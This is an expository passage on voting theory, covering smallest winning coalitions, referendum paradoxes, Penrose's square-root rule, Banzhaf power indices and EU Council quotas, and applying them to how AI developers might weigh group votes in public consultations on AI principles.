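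Rules other than repeated majority votes can have even smaller winning coalitions. In one that Bartholdi and colleagues call cross-committee consensus, each person sits on two committees, pictured as a row and a column of a square grid. If everyone in some row and some column agrees, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority of all voters wins. Two such groups can't make opposing choices, because each group's row shares a person with the other's column. A row and a column contain 2√n − 1 of n people, or 19 of 100.

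The grid requires a square number of people, but a related rule works for any number. People sit in a circle, and the longest unbroken run of identical votes wins. If two runs tie for longest, an ordinary majority vote decides. Among 100 people, a coalition of 19 can again win, by occupying ten consecutive seats and every tenth seat around the rest of the circle, so that its opponents can form runs of at most nine.

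The table compares the smallest winning coalitions for two numbers of voters that all these structures can accommodate.

| Rule | 81 voters | 6,561 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct majority | 41 | 3,281 |
| √n groups of √n people | 25 | 1,681 |
| Repeated majorities in threes | 16 | 256 |
| Cross-committee consensus | 17 | 161 |
| Lower bound for equal roles (√n) | 9 | 81 |

The last row comes from a theorem that every winning coalition under an equitable rule has at least √n members. The argument is simplest when people sit in a circle and moving everyone the same number of seats never changes the outcome. Take a winning coalition with s members and move it k seats. The new set is a winning coalition too, so it must share a member with the old one. Otherwise the two coalitions could vote for different options and both would have to win. So two members of the original coalition sit exactly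 k seats apart. This holds for all n possible values of k (counting zero), but s people make only s² ordered pairs, and each pair accounts for one value of k, so s² is at least n.

For equitable rules in general, Bartholdi and colleagues count the relabellings of people that preserve the outcome, instead of counting seats. Because everyone has an equal role, exactly one in n of these relabellings moves a given person into a given place. Each relabelling must move at least one of the coalition's s members into a place held by a member. There are s² possible moves of this kind, and together they cover at most s²/n of the relabellings. Since every relabelling must be covered, s² is again at least n.

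Bhatnagar shows that the same limit follows from equal decisiveness alone, provided it holds for every shared probability of approving. Suppose there are m winning coalitions of the smallest size, k. Equal decisiveness requires everyone to belong to the same number of them, which is mk/n. So the k members of any one coalition together belong to at most mk²/n different coalitions. Each of the m coalitions must include at least one of these k people, so mk²/n is at least m, and k is at least √n.

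Equitable rules are less dangerous than they look from these numbers, because all the members of a small coalition have to agree and occupy the right places. Even in a direct majority vote, a small bloc can almost control the result when everyone else is evenly divided. If 200 of 10,201 people always vote together and the rest vote by coin flip, the bloc wins about 98% of the time. But that bloc loses if a clear majority opposes it, whereas a well-placed 25.5% in the two-step vote wins even if everyone else votes the other way.

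### Requiring pairs to be interchangeable

When voters have equal roles, a relabelling that preserves outcomes can move any voter into any other's place, but it can't always move two voters into the places of any other two. In the nine-voter rule, voters 1 and 2 share a group but voters 1 and 4 don't, so no such relabelling can move the first pair into the places of the second. Bartholdi and colleagues therefore consider a stricter condition, under which any two voters can take the places of any other two.

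For almost every number of voters, this leaves majority rule as the only neutral and positively responsive rule. "Almost every" means that the share of whole numbers up to n that are exceptions approaches zero as n grows. One exception has seven voters and seven winning coalitions of three. Each pair of voters belongs to exactly one of these coalitions, and any two coalitions share one member, so all pairs are interchangeable even though three of the seven voters can win.

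If any six people can take the places of any other six, majority rule is the only possible rule for every number of voters. With more than 24 voters, it is enough that any four people can take the places of any other four. Both conditions are much weaker than anonymity, so these theorems strengthen May's theorem.

The proof uses group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to show that once enough people can trade places together, every relabelling of the voters that consists of an even number of two-person swaps is possible. If a coalition of fewer than half the voters could win, one of these relabellings would move it into places that none of its members had held. There would then be two winning coalitions with no member in common, which is impossible. Every winning coalition must therefore contain at least half the voters, and only majority rule meets that requirement along with neutrality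 and positive responsiveness. The step from pairs or sixes to all even relabellings depends on the classification of finite simple groups, which took hundreds of mathematicians and thousands of papers.

The pair condition matters to a developer because it prevents outcomes from depending on who shares a group with whom. If they do, some pairs of people can combine their votes more effectively than others, even though every individual has the same role.

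### How often the majority loses

In social choice theory, a referendum paradox occurs when a majority of groups overrules a majority of voters. *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) lists the American presidential elections of 1824, 1876, 1888 and 2000, and it happened again in 2016. In Britain's 1951 election, Labour won 48.7% of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0% and 321 seats. In the towns around Caen in France, left-wing parties won 54.3% of the vote in 2001 but only 26 of the 70 seats on the joint council.

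American states and French towns differ greatly in population, so unequal sizes may have contributed to those results. Feix and colleagues isolated the effect of grouping by calculating how often the paradox occurs when all groups are the same size. With three large groups and coin-flip votes, it occurs 16.2% of the time.

Option A can win two groups out of three but receive fewer votes overall if it loses the third group by more than its margins in the first two combined. If voters choose by coin flip and the groups are large, the three margins follow independent bell curves, so every direction in the three-dimensional space of margins is equally likely. The cases in which A wins the first two groups but loses the third and the overall vote form a cone that covers about 2.7% of all directions. There are six such cones, because any of the three groups can be the one that differs from the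 other two, and either option can win the majority of groups.

Feix and colleagues also tried a model in which every possible vote count within a group is equally likely, so a group of 101 is as likely to split 90–11 as 51–50. The probability of the paradox falls to 12.5%, because one group's margin is larger than the other two combined less often when margins are spread evenly than when they follow a bell curve.

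In the coin-flip model, the probability that the majority of voters and the majority of groups favor different sides rises to about 20% as the number of groups grows. With many large groups, the lead in votes and the lead in groups won behave like two bell-curve variables with a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80. These have opposite signs with probability arccos(√(2/π))/π, or about 0.206. In the model with equally likely vote counts, the correlation is about 0.87 and the limit is one in six.

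In a direct vote of 10,201 people, each person's decisiveness under the coin-flip model is about 0.0079. Splitting them into 101 groups of 101 multiplies this by the same 0.80, giving about 0.0063. The two-step vote therefore reduces everyone's decisiveness equally, by about a fifth.

The 20% figure applies to very close votes. If 10,201 people vote by flipping coins, the margin is under 70 votes about half the time. Feix and colleagues find that when one option has a substantial lead, increasing the number of groups makes the paradox less likely, because the leading option then wins most of them. So the paradox would not affect a principle with 80% support spread evenly across groups, but it might affect one with 51%.

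An uneven spread of supporters can also overturn a larger lead. *Electoral David vs Goliath* (2020) simulates elections with a million voters in 100 districts. When each party's voters are more concentrated in particular districts, the less popular party usually wins more seats. When voters form many small communities instead of a few large ones, the more popular party gains. Small communities mix more evenly across districts, so more districts resemble the whole electorate and elect the more popular party.

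### Redrawing the groups

Suppose voters 5 and 9 in the nine-voter example trade groups instead of votes. The second group now contains voters 4, 6 and 9, and the third contains 5, 7 and 8. B wins both groups 2–1, as it did when the two voters swapped votes. The results of a rule that violates anonymity in this way therefore also depend on how voters are divided into groups.

Nine people can form three groups of three in 280 ways. If five of them support A and four support B, B wins two of the three groups, and therefore the vote, in 60 of those groupings, or about 21%. B needs at least four supporters to win two groups, so A always wins a 6–3 vote. Dindar, Laffond and Laine (2017) study this paradox for any number of options, and ask whether voters' preferences and their distribution across districts can make indirect and direct elections disagree.

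An organiser who knows how people will vote can exploit this on a much larger scale. Suppose 10,201 people are split into 101 groups of 101, and 70% support A while 30% support B. The organiser can put 51 supporters of B in each of 51 groups, using 2,601 of the roughly 3,060 available. B then wins because it has a majority in most of the groups.

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are open to gerrymandering (drawing boundaries to favour one side), but regard this as a separate question from equity. That distinction makes sense when geography or an independent body fixes the groups in advance, but it is harder to maintain when the developer draws the groups after seeing people's opinions, because the developer may then have more influence over the result than any voter.

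Drawing the groups at random solves most of the problem. If 51% of the 10,201 people support A, B wins only about 0.4% of the time with random groups of 101. If 50.5% support A, B wins about 9% of the time. Random grouping also restores a form of anonymity. Before the draw, swapping two people's votes doesn't change either option's chance of winning, although it can still change the result once the groups are drawn.

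### Councils made up of councils

Multi-stage majority voting was studied before equitable rules. The economist Yasusuke Murakami defined a general form of majority decision as a hierarchy of voting councils. *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision* (Fishburn, 1971) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule on two options to have that form. *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives* (Fine, 1972) did the same for what Fine called representative rules, which take simple majority votes over the results of earlier simple majority votes.

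These characterisations identify the rules that people can build from majority votes, and many of those rules give voters very unequal influence. Bartholdi and colleagues describe 1,000 voters in three counties, where voter 1 is the only voter in the first county, voter 2 is the only voter in the second and everyone else is in the third. Each county decides by majority vote, and the majority of counties determines the outcome, so if voters 1 and 2 agree, they win, whatever the other 998 want.

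A hierarchy gives everyone the same role if all councils at the same level have the same number of members. The nine-voter rule and the arrangement of 81 people in four layers of threes both meet this condition. When groups differ in size, the developer has to decide how much each group's result should count.

Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, notes that representative majorities treat the two options equally, so they satisfy neutrality. If people can abstain, however, representative majorities can violate positive responsiveness as well as anonymity. Suppose A wins one of three groups, B wins another and the third ties, so the overall result is a tie. If someone in the first group switches from abstaining to supporting A, her group still chooses A and the overall result is still a tie, whereas May's positive responsiveness condition requires her vote to break it.

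### Small-group deliberation about AI

A process in which people deliberate about AI could easily take majority votes in groups of equal size and then count the groups, because discussion works better in small groups and asking each one for a single recommendation is tempting. Neither Anthropic's 2023 process nor OpenAI's 2025 study did this.

Suppose 1,001 people discuss a proposed principle at 77 tables of 13. If each table reports its majority view and the developer follows most of the tables, the principle can pass with seven supporters at each of 39 tables, a total of 273 people, or 27% of the participants. Under the coin-flip model, each person has about a 2.1% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 2.5% in a direct vote.

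The coin-flip figure also assumes that people at the same table vote independently, which is unlikely after a day of persuading one another. A developer that wants the benefits of discussion without these effects can let people talk at their tables and then count all 1,001 votes together. The discussion may still change people's minds, and the seating may affect how, but it won't affect how much each vote counts.

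## Weighted votes for groups of unequal size

When all groups are the same size, one vote per group gives every participant the same decisiveness. Countries and opinion clusters are seldom equal in size, so a developer who lets each group vote as a bloc has to choose how many votes each bloc gets. In 1946, the psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed that a group's voting power should grow with the square root of its size. He meant this square-root rule for the General Assembly of the United Nations, which, according to *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he hoped would grow into a kind of federal world government.

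### Why the square root

Suppose a group of n people, where n is odd, votes yes or no on a principle. One member is decisive within the group only if the other n − 1 split evenly. If we write 2j for n − 1, there are 2^(2j) ways for the others to vote, and (2j)!/(j!)² of them are even splits. Under the coin-flip model, the probability of an even split is therefore (2j)!/(j!)² divided by 2^(2j).

Stirling's formula approximates a factorial m! by √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. Substituting this for each factorial reduces the probability to 1/√(πj), which is about √(2/(πn)) because j is about n/2. The probability is about 0.080 for a group of 101, 0.040 for a group of 401 and 0.027 for a group of 901. The largest group is about nine times the size of the smallest, but its members have a third of the chance.

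As in the nine-voter rule, a person's chance of deciding the final outcome is her chance of being decisive within her group of n people, √(2/(πn)), times the group's chance of being decisive. The first factor is proportional to 1/√n, so people in groups of different sizes have equal influence only if a group's chance of being decisive is proportional to √n.

Votes in proportion to size would therefore favour large groups. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, uses small blocs in a large electorate to show that people gain influence by voting as a bloc, and gain more in a bigger one. A lone voter has full control of one vote. If three voters must cast their votes together, as their majority decides, each controls all three votes half the time, which is equivalent to 1.5 votes. The same calculation gives 1.88 votes for a member of a bloc of five, 2.18 for a bloc of seven and 2.46 for a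 bloc of nine.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, attribute a second argument for square roots to Morriss. When a delegate votes yes for a group in which k people approve and n − k object, the objectors cancel out an equal number of supporters, so the delegate represents only the difference between the two. Under the coin-flip model, that difference averages about √(2n/π), or 8 people in a group of 101 and 24 in a group of 901. If the groups are large, giving each delegate votes in proportion to this average and deciding by simple majority minimises the expected number of people who disagree with the result.

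Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate the point with an imaginary union of 100 million people, made up of one state of 49 million, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. A proposal has the support of 25 million people in the largest state, 4 million in each middle-sized state and two thirds of each small one, or 39% of the whole population. With votes in proportion to population, the proposal passes by 52 to 48, because the largest state casts all 49 of its votes in favour. With square-root votes (7, 4 and 1), it fails by 10 to 12.

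The example is favourable to square-root votes. Suppose instead that 45 million people in the largest state approve, along with 7 million in each middle-sized state and, as before, two thirds of each small one. Then 68% of the population is in favour, but each state still votes the same way, so the square-root votes reject the proposal. Square-root votes work well when groups are closely divided, as large groups almost always are if each member decides by coin flip, but badly when a large group is nearly unanimous.

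### Votes and voting power

Under Penrose's rule, a group's power should be proportional to √n, but giving it votes in that proportion does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of three one-person groups, Ana had 3/7 of the weight but no more power over the verdict than Ben, who had 2/7.

Banzhaf made this argument in 1965, in a law review article called *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, and some local governments hoped to comply by giving each representative votes in proportion to the population of the representative's district. Banzhaf objected that such plans should be judged by each representative's ability to affect whether a measure passes. A plan that seems to share out votes fairly can leave the representatives of some small towns with no such ability. New York's highest court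 adopted the argument in 1967, when it ruled against two weighted voting plans and required county boards to support such plans with computer analyses. According to *Voting Power Measurement*, the Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting and required legislative districts of equal size.

The problem arises even with three groups. Suppose groups of 101, 401 and 901 people vote on a principle. The square roots of their sizes are very nearly 10, 20 and 30, so the developer gives them 10, 20 and 30 votes and adopts the principle if it gets more than 30 of the 60.

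Passing the principle takes more than 30 votes. The largest group has 30 and the other two have 30 together, so the principle passes when the largest group and at least one of the others approve. The largest group is decisive unless both of the others reject, so its decisiveness is 3/4. The middle group is decisive only when the largest approves and the smallest rejects, so its decisiveness is 1/4. The smallest group's decisiveness is also 1/4, although it has half as many votes as the middle group.

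Multiplying by the chance of being decisive within the group gives about 0.020 for a member of the smallest group, 0.010 for a member of the middle group and 0.020 for a member of the largest. A member of the middle group therefore has half the influence of a member of either other group.

The table compares this with other ways of assigning votes to the same three groups. In each case the principle needs more than half of the votes.

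| Votes for the three groups | Decisiveness of each group | Member of the 101 | Member of the 401 | Member of the 901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| In proportion to size (101, 401, 901) | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Rounded square roots (10, 20, 30) | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Exact square roots (10.05, 20.02, 30.02) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

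If votes are proportional to group size, the largest group has 901 of 1,403 votes and decides everything, so more than a third of the participants have no influence on the result. One vote per group favors small groups instead, giving a member of the smallest group three times the influence of a member of the largest.

The votes in the last two rows differ only by rounding. The exact square roots add up to 60.09, so a majority is anything above 30.05. The two smaller groups together have 30.07 and can now win, while the largest has 30.02 and still can't win alone. Any two groups can therefore win, just as if each had one vote. A change of less than half a percent in the votes lowers the largest group's decisiveness from 3/4 to 1/2.

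No other choice of votes would equalise influence here. If ω combinations of group verdicts adopt the principle, and group x approves in ω(x) of them, then x is decisive in 2ω(x) − ω of the four ways the other two groups can vote. Since 2ω(x) is always even, these numbers are either odd for all three groups or even for all three. Equal influence would require the groups to be decisive in one, two and three of the four cases, which is impossible because two is even while one and three are odd.

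A lottery can make participants equally decisive, which fixed votes cannot. If the developer picks one of the three groups at random, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and follows its majority, every participant has a decisiveness of about 0.013. This is lower than the 0.021 each would have in a direct vote of all 1,403 people.

### More groups

With many groups, the mismatch between votes and power usually shrinks. Penrose gave an approximation for this case in 1952. If no group has a large share of the total and a simple majority decides, a group with w votes has a decisiveness of about w × √(2/(πS)), where S is the sum of the squares of all the groups' votes. Only w differs between groups, so power is roughly proportional to votes.

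If there are ten groups of each of the three sizes, with 10, 20 and 30 votes per group as before, the groups' decisiveness is about 0.067, 0.134 and 0.204. This is close to the ratio of 1 to 2 to 3 that three groups could not achieve. The decisiveness of an individual member is about 0.0053, 0.0053 and 0.0054, respectively.

Penrose did not prove his approximation, and it has exceptions. *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2003) gives an example with one voter of small weight and n voters of equal, larger weight. If n is odd, the large voters can never tie, and the small voter has too few votes to overturn even the narrowest result, so its power is zero. If n is even, it has as much power as each of the others. Its power therefore keeps alternating between zero and an equal share, however many large voters join.

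*The Power Index and the Electoral College* (Sickels, 1968) contains small examples of the same effect. When three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes, any two of them form a majority, so all three are equally powerful. If another voter with 3 votes joins, the voter with 1 vote can never change the outcome. Similarly, if a developer gives one small country a reduced vote among many equal ones, adding one more country could leave the small one with no influence.

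Lindner and Machover prove that, as more groups join, power ratios converge to vote ratios under simple majority rule if two conditions hold. First, the groups' votes must take only finitely many values, all positive whole numbers. Second, the values that keep recurring must have no common divisor greater than 1. The thirty groups meet both conditions once we divide their votes by ten, which changes no result. The exception with the small voter fails the second condition whenever the larger weight is a whole number above 1, because only that weight recurs.

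Lindner and Machover conjecture that convergence is almost certain when the weights are drawn at random, and for other quotas too. But for decisiveness under the coin-flip model, *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) lists a proven result only at a quota of one half, though another measure of power, the Shapley-Shubik index, has one for every quota. In practice, shares of power often match shares of the votes well with a few dozen groups. For the 27-state voting rule in the EU's Treaty of Nice, Lindner and Machover report that each state's share of power was within 10% of its share of the votes.

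### Choosing the quota as well

Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, found a way to remove most of the remaining gap. They studied the Council of the European Union, where one minister votes on behalf of each member state, and proposed giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population. They then varied the quota, the share of the votes that a proposal needs to pass. At most quotas, some states had more power than their votes implied and others had less. With the 25 member states of the time, a quota of 62% nearly eliminated all of these discrepancies.

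The best quota depends on the groups' sizes, and Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an approximate formula for it:

q = ½ × (1 + √(sum of the sizes) / (sum of the square roots of the sizes)).

If the groups vote by coin flip, the number of votes in favour roughly follows a bell curve centred on half the total. The formula sets the quota one standard deviation above the centre, where the curve is almost straight because it is changing from bending downwards to bending upwards. A group with w votes is decisive when the other groups' votes in favour fall in a stretch of length w just below the quota. Because the curve is almost straight there, the probability of this is almost exactly proportional to w. If the quota were at the centre, where the curve bends, groups with many votes would be decisive somewhat more often than in proportion to their votes.

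For a union of 27 states that still included the United Kingdom, Słomczyński and Życzkowski put the best quota at 61.4%. Germany, with 82.5 million people, would have had 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power. Malta, with 400,000 people, would have had 0.66% of each. Newspapers called the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise, after the two researchers' university in Kraków.

The governments chose a double majority instead, under which a proposal needs the support of 55% of the states, together containing 65% of the population. By Słomczyński and Życzkowski's figures for the 2004 version, Germany's share of the power rises to 11.87% and Malta's to 1.58%, while middle-sized states lose. Dividing each state's power by the square root of its population gives a measure of each citizen's influence. Compared with a Greek, a German has about one and a half times the influence and a Maltese almost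 three times. In *Invariably Suboptimal*, Kirsch and Langner (2008) looked for quotas that would bring the Nice and Lisbon treaties closer to the square-root rule, but both stayed far from it even at the best quota. Adjusting the quota helps only when the voting weights are already about right.

Under the higher quota, the probability that a proposal passes in the coin-flip model tends to 15.9% as the number of groups grows, which is the chance of landing more than one standard deviation above the centre. Everyone's decisiveness falls by about two fifths compared with simple majority rule. The higher quota also favours the existing text, which may suit a council of governments better than a developer who wants to know what the public prefers.

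The formula also works only when there are a fair number of groups. For the groups of 101, 401 and 901, it gives a quota of 81%, or 49 of the 60 votes. A proposal can reach that quota only if both larger groups support it, and their votes are enough without the smallest group, so its members have no influence. As the number of groups grows, the recommended quota falls towards one half.

### The Electoral College

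Banzhaf's best-known application was to US presidential elections. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so the election is a two-step vote with groups of very unequal size. Each state has as many electoral votes as members of Congress, which gives small states more votes per resident. Many people therefore assumed that the system favoured residents of small states.

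Using the 1960 census, Banzhaf reached the opposite conclusion. New York had about 74 times the population of Alaska, so a New Yorker had about one ninth of an Alaskan's chance of deciding how their state voted. But New York had 43 electoral votes to Alaska's 3, so overall a New Yorker had 1.8 times the influence of an Alaskan. Residents of the District of Columbia had the least influence. A New Yorker had 3.312 times as much as they did, a Californian 3.162 times and an Alaskan 1.838 times.

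Like all coin-flip figures, these describe the rules and not anyone's real chance of deciding an election, as Banzhaf was careful to say.

He also examined a proposal to split each state's electoral votes in proportion to the votes its residents cast. This reverses the result. Each vote would shift a share of the state's electoral votes equal to their total divided by the number of voters, so an Alaskan would have had more than five times the influence of a New Yorker. The two calculations use the same populations and numbers of electoral votes, and differ only in whether a state's electoral votes are split or all go to the winner.

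### What an AI process would need

The square-root rule could apply to a developer's consultation if the question is yes or no, each group submits a single winning answer, and people vote independently, each as likely to approve as to reject.

A panel much like the one in OpenAI's 2025 study might have 333 Americans and 37 people from each of 18 other countries, with each country voting as a bloc on one proposed principle. The American group is nine times as large as each of the others, so under square-root weighting it gets three votes and each other group gets one.

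| Votes for the US and for each other country | Votes needed | Decisiveness of an American | Decisiveness of anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (in proportion to size) | 14 of 27 | 0.042 | 0.0024 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 of 19 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 3 and 1 (square roots) | 11 of 21 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 3 and 1, with a higher quota | 13 of 21 | 0.0157 | 0.0154 |

Giving countries votes in proportion to their size gives an American about 18 times the influence of anyone else, even though it looks like the obvious democratic choice. One vote per country gives her a third of the influence of anyone else. Votes in proportion to the square root of size bring the two within 16% of each other. The quota formula sets the threshold at 62.4%, or about 13 of the 21 votes, and requiring 13 reduces the difference to about 2%. A direct vote of all 999 people would give everyone the same 0.025 chance of casting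 the deciding vote without weights or a quota formula, so a developer needs a separate reason to have countries vote as blocs.

OpenAI's participants ranked four answers instead of voting yes or no. With more than two options, there is no single even split at which one person's vote decides the result. A developer could apply the rule to a separate vote on each pair of answers, but the results may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

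Independence is the most doubtful condition, since people from one country often share opinions and opinion clusters group people by the opinions they share. The rule also fails when voters are independent but lean one way. If everyone approves with probability 0.6, a member of a group of 101 is decisive within it about 1% of the time, but a member of a group of 901 only about 3 times in 10 billion, whereas the square-root rule assumes the second chance is about a third of the first. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that real voters don't fit the model, but defend it as a neutral basis for rules that must last, because patterns of agreement vary from issue to issue and change over time. That defence is stronger for a permanent council than for a single consultation, where the developer already has the answers and can see who agrees with whom.

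When groups report percentages, as in Banzhaf's proportional plan, the second condition fails and the square-root rule no longer applies. The square root came from the chance that one person tips her group from no to yes, and a percentage has no tipping point. As in the case of the 900 and the 100, a person's marginal influence is her group's weight divided by its size, however the others answer. Equal influence therefore requires weights proportional to group size, whether or not people vote independently.

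Square-root weights, which are right for bloc votes, are therefore wrong for percentages. If the 19 countries report approval rates, a weight of 3 for the United States and 1 for each other country gives an American a third of the influence of anyone else. Raising the American weight to 9 gives each of the 999 participants 1/999 of the influence. The same holds if the principle passes when the weighted average exceeds one half. The final result is then a yes or no, but each country's approval rate still enters the average without being rounded to a yes or no first.

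## Group weights when members of a group think alike

The square-root rule assumes that members of a group vote independently, as if each flipped a coin. People who share a country or an outlook tend to agree, so an even split in a large group is much rarer than the rule implies.

Suppose each group has an underlying level of support for a principle, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and each member approves with that probability. As before, a member of a group of n people (n odd) is decisive within it only if the other n − 1 split evenly. If p is the level of support and 2j = n − 1, the probability of an even split is (2j)!/(j!)² × p^j × (1 − p)^j. We average this over all levels of support by integrating p^j × (1 − p)^j from 0 to 1, which gives (j!)²/(2j + 1)!. The factorials cancel, so the average probability of being decisive is 1/(2j + 1), which is exactly 1/n.

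A shortcut gives the same answer. In this model, the number of approvals among the other n − 1 people is equally likely to be any of the n values from 0 to n − 1. Only one of those values is an even split, so the probability of an even split is 1/n.

A member of a group of 101 is therefore decisive within it with probability 0.0099, and a member of a group of 901 with probability 0.0011. The ratio is about nine to one, compared with three to one under the coin-flip model. Each group is still as likely to approve as to reject, so the second step works as before. Equal influence now requires a group's power to be proportional to n. If a developer made power proportional to √n instead, a member of the group of 101 would have about three times the influence of a member of the group of 901.

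### How much agreement it takes

For most principles, a developer can rule out some levels of support in advance. Suppose the level of support in a group of n people follows a bell curve centered on 50%, with standard deviation s. A member's chance of being decisive within the group is then √(2/(πn)), the chance if everyone voted by coin flip, divided by approximately √(1 + 4ns²).

If 4ns² is far below 1, the divisor is close to 1 and the square-root rule holds. If it is far above 1, the chance is nearly proportional to 1/n. The change from one to the other happens around a group size of 1/(4s²), which is 100 people if s is five percentage points and 2,500 if s is one point. If s is five points, a member of the group of 101 has a chance of about 0.056 and a member of the group of 901 has a chance of about 0.0084, a ratio of 6.7.

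Even tiny shared swings of opinion make the square-root rule wrong for a country of millions. Chance differences between individuals matter more in a panel with 37 people per country, so shared swings outweigh them only when s exceeds about eight points.

### Vote margins in real elections

If people voted independently, each as if flipping a fair coin, the typical margin as a share of the vote would be proportional to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. An electorate 100 times as large would then have a tenth of the margin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked this against the presidential vote in each US state from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, which means that an electorate 100 times as large has about half the margin.

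They repeated the test on contested races for the US House of Representatives (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and both chambers of state legislatures (1984–90), and on European national elections (1950–98). In every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Overall, they estimated it at roughly −0.1.

With that exponent, a voter's chance of being decisive within her group falls as n^−0.9, so a group's fair number of votes would grow as n^0.9. A group nine times as large as another would get about seven times as many votes, compared with three times as many under the square-root rule. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power, because votes proportional to group size are close to it and easier to explain. They conclude that proportional votes are "basically fair".

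They also disagree with Banzhaf about the Electoral College. Using forecasts for presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, they found that a voter's chance of deciding the election depended very little on her state's size. Voters in the smallest states had a slight advantage, because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

Gelman and colleagues argue that the coin-flip model fails because of swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters doesn't average this out. To test this, they adjusted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, and built imaginary states from random congressional districts. This removed the national, state and regional swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts.

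The evidence is strong for large electorates choosing between parties. It is weaker for a few dozen people voting on a chatbot's principles, partly because groups that small are near or below the turning point and partly because opinions about AI may not swing the way party loyalties do.

### The veil of ignorance

Defenders of the coin-flip model reply that it was never meant to predict votes. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) defines a priori voting power as the part of a voter's power that comes solely from the decision rule. On this view, people designing a constitution should work behind a veil of ignorance, knowing which group each voter belongs to but nothing about anyone's opinions. They therefore have no grounds for treating one combination of votes as more likely than another.

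*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) concedes that real voting is far from random. Like Życzkowski and Słomczyński, it notes that voting patterns change, and it adds that Europe may differ from America. It concludes that, without better data, square-root votes seem to be the best available choice. Data from European national elections weaken this argument because they showed the same pattern as the American data.

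Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore temporary political patterns. Nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because their voters are less likely to be decisive in lopsided elections. But treating all voters equally doesn't require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. The model that gives 1/n also treats every member of a group alike and favours neither side. Its only added assumption is that people in the same group tend to vote alike.

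This seems to me the better argument, because people behind a veil of ignorance can know that groups lean without knowing which way each one leans. Someone who knows nothing could also assume, with equal reason, either that every combination of votes is equally likely or that every level of support is, and the two assumptions lead to different weights.

### Weights that maximise satisfaction

Some economists instead choose weights to give as many people as possible the result they want. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, score each person +1 if she gets her preferred result and −1 if she doesn't, and look for the rule with the highest expected total.

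Their answer uses each group's surplus, the expected number of members who agree with its vote minus the expected number who disagree. Morriss's argument for square-root votes used the same quantity under the coin-flip model. If opinions in different groups are independent, knowing one group's vote doesn't help predict opinions in another. The expected gain from adopting the proposal is then the sum of the surpluses of the groups that voted yes, minus the sum for those that voted no. Adopting the proposal whenever this gain is positive maximises expected satisfaction, so each group's best weight is its surplus.

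Barberà and Jackson illustrate this with two groups of one person and one group of three, where each person votes by coin flip. The group of three splits 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so its expected surplus is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two groups can win, and the expected total score is 1.75. If weights are proportional to size, the group of three decides alone, and the expected total falls to 1.5. A direct vote of all five people would give 1.875.

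If opponents of a change stand to lose γ times as much as its supporters stand to gain, the group weights stay the same, but the threshold for passing the change rises to γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight, so a two-thirds requirement is best when γ is 2. A developer that requires a supermajority to amend its principles implicitly assumes that a change harms its opponents more than it benefits its supporters.

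Barberà and Jackson connect weights with group size by dividing each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, while different blocks vote independently. If blocks are the same size in every country, a larger country has more of them, and its surplus grows roughly with the square root of its population. If every country has the same number of blocks, a country with twice the population has blocks twice as large, and the best weights are proportional to population.

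Barberà and Jackson compared the two versions with rules for the Council of the European Union. With blocks of one million people, Germany has 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, while France has 59 blocks and a weight of 6.2. Such weights account for 96% of the variation in the number of votes each country had under the Treaty of Nice, compared with 81% for population. The draft EU constitution used proportional weights instead. Barberà and Jackson suspect that real countries fall between the two versions, since small countries have more than one block but probably fewer than large countries.

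Maximising total satisfaction can disadvantage small groups. Suppose two groups have one member each, a third has five, and everyone votes by coin flip. The best weights let any two groups outvote the third, so the people in the one-member groups get their way 75% of the time. If two more people join the large group, the best weights let it decide alone, and the people in the one-member groups get their way only 50% of the time.

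### When satisfaction and influence need different weights

Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens compared weights by two standards, the highest average satisfaction and the most equal satisfaction. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies* (Beisbart and Hartmann, 2010) reports this comparison and repeats it in simulations of the 27-member EU. When all citizens have independent interests, square-root weights with a simple majority give the highest average satisfaction and come close to equalizing satisfaction.

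When citizens of the same state have identical interests, the two standards conflict. Proportional weights give the highest average because a large state's vote stands for more people, but equality requires one vote per state because each state behaves like a single person. Beisbart and Hartmann call the case of independent citizens unstable, since even a small interest shared by a whole state can make the results resemble those for identical interests.

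Both standards differ from equal influence. If members of a group always agree, no individual in a group of three or more is decisive, whatever the group's weight. Yet these members get their way more often if their group has more power. The model in which every level of support is equally likely is less extreme and can be used to compare all three aims.

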